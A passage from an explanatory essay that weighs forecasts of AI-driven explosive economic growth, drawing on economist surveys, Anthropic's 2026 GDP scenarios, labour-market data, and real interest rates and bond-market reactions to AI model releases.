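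Slow diffusion would make growth slower as well as later. If AI raised output fourteenfold over 70 years, the time electricity took to spread, growth would average only 3.8% a year. An economist can therefore expect AI to transform the economy completely and still forecast growth rates that have occurred before.

AI as capable as in the rapid scenario, though, probably would not spread as slowly as electricity did. People had to work out for themselves how to rebuild factories around electric motors. AI that can run a company could plan its own introduction, and a new firm built around it would have no old habits to change. For this reason, Davidson's definition of sufficiently advanced AI includes speeding up the use of new technology. The economists' forecast therefore relies most on the comparison with electricity in the rapid scenario, where that comparison is weakest. Regulation, construction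 and customers' distrust could still cause long delays, and greater intelligence would not necessarily shorten them.

### Early signs in the data

AI products have sold quickly but have so far had little measurable effect on the whole economy. In 2026, The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, found that American productivity growth was only slightly above its 2004–2019 trend, and judged that the excitement reflected expectations more than hard data.

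Some occupations show signs of change. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall but could not link it to whether firms had adopted AI. According to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, economists at the Federal Reserve Board found that growth in programming jobs had nearly halved since ChatGPT came out, while the Yale Budget Lab found no AI-driven change in the labour market so far.

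These figures are weak evidence about how quickly firms would adopt a virtual worker. They fit the economists' expectation of slow diffusion, but they would look much the same if firms were adopting AI promptly and it could not yet do most jobs.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic test in 2021. He built a model in which growth can become infinite and checked whether the changes it predicts were happening, according to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). He concluded that such a take-off was not near.

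If machines were replacing labour fast enough to cause explosive growth, productivity growth should be speeding up and a rising share of income should be going to the owners of machines. Productivity growth has barely changed, and Jones and Tonetti found that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen since 2000. But both signs might appear only shortly before a take-off. If AI remains unable to do some essential tasks until the 2040s, for example, the data could look ordinary until then.

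### From America in 2050 to the world in 2100

The survey's forecasts end half a century before 2100. If sufficiently advanced AI arrives in 2045, as Erdil expected, the economy would have no time to build the robots before the forecasts end. The all-things-considered forecast of 2.5% therefore provides almost no evidence about growth in the second half of the century.

The rapid scenario is more informative because it assumes AI and capable robots exist by 2030, which leaves 15 to 20 years for growth to speed up. In the earlier calculation, where the number of robots doubles every year, growth passes 30% about seven years after factories have built the first 10 million. Economists who accept the scenario and still forecast 3.5% growth must either reject that calculation or expect obstacles to last for decades. They might expect faster growth later, but the growth rate would have to rise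 almost ninefold after 2050 to become explosive.

Uneven progress could explain this conflict if some respondents imagined AI that fitted most of the scenario's description but lacked a few essential abilities. Karger and colleagues told respondents that progress might be uneven, and respondents chose the scenario that best matched their expectations overall. The missing abilities would then be weak links that limit growth, and a forecast of 3.5% would make sense.

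The forecasts also cover only the United States, which produces a little over a quarter of world output. If America grew by 30% a year and everywhere else by 3%, GWP would grow by only about 10%. Explosive growth could also begin in China while American growth stayed ordinary. The survey is a good reason to put the conditional probability of explosive growth below Davidson's 60%, but it is hard to say how far below, because nobody asked the economists about 30% growth, the whole world or 2100.

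### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the company behind some of the leading AI models, gives much higher numbers. It calculates three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030. Charles Jones, one of the co-authors, also developed a model with Tonetti that put income only 13% above trend by 2060.

| Scenario | US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Workers' share of income in 2030 |
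|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 59% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 56% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | 45% |

Growth reaches 15% a year in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The share of income that goes to workers, now about 60%, would be a useful sign of which path the economy is on.

Adoption explains much of the difference between the scenarios. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, AI in the substantial scenario could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of that work without it. The extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. In that scenario, AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks, and firms adopt it fast enough that it does almost half of today's knowledge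 work by 2030.

Growth of 15% a year could not last long in this model, because the model has no advanced robots. Workers receive 60% of income, and about 62% of them do knowledge work. With the model's elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, unless firms also added machines, output would only about double even if AI did all knowledge work for free and every displaced worker found a physical job. Growth of 15% a year would use up that gain in five years. But research by AI adds less than 1% to productivity by 2030 in the model, which Korinek and colleagues think is probably too low. The extreme scenario is therefore a poor guide to growth after 2030, which could be lower or higher.

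Anthropic benefits if customers and investors believe that AI will soon be worth trillions of dollars. According to the Financial Express, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented the extreme scenario, in which American GDP reaches $44 trillion, at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in October. He admitted that the figure sounded far-fetched but said that it follows if the technology keeps improving. The same scenario leaves nearly one in five knowledge workers unemployed, though, which makes it poor advertising. Anthropic also asked outside economists, including Acemoglu, to criticise a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the model understated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

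The public's forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In Anthropic's survey of 10,980 American adults, Korinek and colleagues asked what AI would be able to do, how widely others would use it and how much more productive it would make them. With the typical answers as inputs, the model puts GDP in 2030 about 10% above its level without AI. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median for the same period was 2.4%, about the current rate. People may expect AI to have large effects on each task without expecting a large effect on the whole economy, or they may answer a question about GDP by repeating the recent figure. Economists could be doing the same, though they have better reasons to trust the long-run trend.

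### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a short statement, "We Must Act Now". AP quotes its central claim, that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. The signatories included several senior people at AI companies and, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), sixteen Nobel laureates. Anton Korinek, the lead author of Anthropic's scenarios, was one of the four organisers.

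The statement and the survey are compatible, although they sound very different. The signatories wrote that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and "could" have these effects, but they gave no dates or growth rates. Acemoglu signed, although his ten-year forecast is among the lowest. Someone who thinks an economic upheaval has a 5% chance can reasonably want governments to prepare for it. A change larger than the Industrial Revolution also need not involve growth of 30%, since growth after that revolution was only about 3%.

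### Interest rates as a forecast

Survey respondents lose little if they are wrong about 2050, but investors in long-term bonds can lose a lot of money. The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation. Their yield is a real interest rate, the return a lender earns after inflation.

Chow and colleagues argue that this rate should rise if investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. In the simplest model,

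r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ is how impatient people are, and γ is how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If growth is 30%, the rate is 31%. Even with γ at 0.5, near the bottom of the usual range, it would be 16%.

These figures assume that everyone is certain about growth. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of 30% growth for the next ten years and a 90% chance of 2% growth. Average growth is then 4.8%, which seems to imply an interest rate of 5.8%. But that is too high. Investors who were fourteen times richer would hardly care about the bond's payment, so its price depends mostly on how much they would value the payment if growth stayed normal. The calculation should therefore average the value of the payment in each case:

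1/(1 + r)^10 = 0.9/(1.03)^10 + 0.1/(1.31)^10

This gives a rate of 4.0%, only one point above normal. The effect is smaller on longer bonds because it is spread over more years. Davidson's 2021 figures give a 27% chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century. Even if investors placed all of that probability within the next 30 years, the 30-year rate would rise by only about one percentage point.

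Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post, which pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. Low rates are hard to reconcile with near certainty that explosive growth is coming soon, but they are much weaker evidence against a 10% or 20% chance.

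### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields are no longer low. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, reports that 30-year TIPS yielded 3.19% on 23 November and that the 10-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. By early December the 10-year yield was 2.95% (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). In November, the government auctioned 10-year TIPS at the highest real rate since 2002.

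With the same values for ρ and γ, a yield of 3.19% corresponds to per-person growth of 2.2% a year, close to the American average since 1870. But the yield could also reflect a sizeable chance of explosive growth. The size of that chance depends on what 30-year bonds would have yielded without AI, which nobody knows. If they would have yielded 2%, a 29% chance of growth explosive enough to make investors far richer by 2056 would explain the difference. If they would have yielded 3.19% anyway, the implied chance is zero.

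High yields also have many ordinary explanations. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), a report on the November auction, notes that prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October and that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026) finds that real rates have risen across advanced economies. AI can raise rates even if nobody expects explosive growth, because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that weaker housing investment had offset this pressure as of August. Real yields were much higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, and explosive growth did not follow.

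### What happens when companies release new models

Looking at yields around AI news should remove some of these other influences. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken the releases as signs of faster growth.

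Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later around the time of each release. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. To test whether the overall fall could be due to chance, they compared the releases with randomly chosen dates in the same years. Chance would produce a change this large about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 13% of the time over a window of 30, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

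In the simplest model, falling yields mean that each release made investors expect slower growth, or made them think extinction or limitless abundance less likely. Money would be worthless after either outcome. Over 30 releases, the total fall in expected annual growth would have been about 1.5 percentage points. It is hard to believe that better AI made investors that much gloomier about growth.

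Economists have proposed several other explanations. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Lustig and Paron, suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against an American default. The pattern may also depend on which releases researchers count. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields rose by about 0.1 points around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When he included these models, the combined effect of all the releases was barely distinguishable from zero.

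Investors seem to react to AI news, but nobody can yet convert their reaction into a growth forecast. Bond yields also rose over the past year while AI was improving very quickly, so other forces must have outweighed any fall around AI releases.

### Why bonds are a poor guide to this century

Perhaps only a few investors believe in explosive growth. They could bet on higher interest rates, but they might lose money for years before others agreed, and they may not have enough to move such a large market. Chow and colleagues reply that yields would rise even if most households ignored AI, provided that financial markets expected the growth. That is true, but the doubt is about whether markets would expect it.

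Some companies are already betting heavily on AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and were forecast to spend about double that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the model implies expectations of high but very uncertain GDP growth. However, only a few companies hold those expectations, and investors have recently become less confident in AI shares. Share prices are also harder to interpret than bond prices, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

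A more basic problem is that the gains from AI might go to few people, while the equation for interest rates treats everyone as equally affected by growth. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Owners of shares get much richer, while people who depend on wages have reason to save in safe bonds. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In that model, a household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. If reasonable models differ on whether AI would raise or lower interest rates, bond yields cannot confirm or rule out explosive growth.

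New products could also keep interest rates low. If AI led to a treatment that added decades of healthy life, for example, people might value extra money in the future as much as they do now, even if they were much richer. They would then have no reason to save less, so faster growth would not raise interest rates.

The longest American government bonds last 30 years, so one sold today matures in 2056. Even a 50-year bond would mature in 2076, before Davidson's deadline for a virtual worker. If sufficiently advanced AI arrived in 2060 and growth passed 30% in 2080, today's yields could be accurate without reflecting either event.
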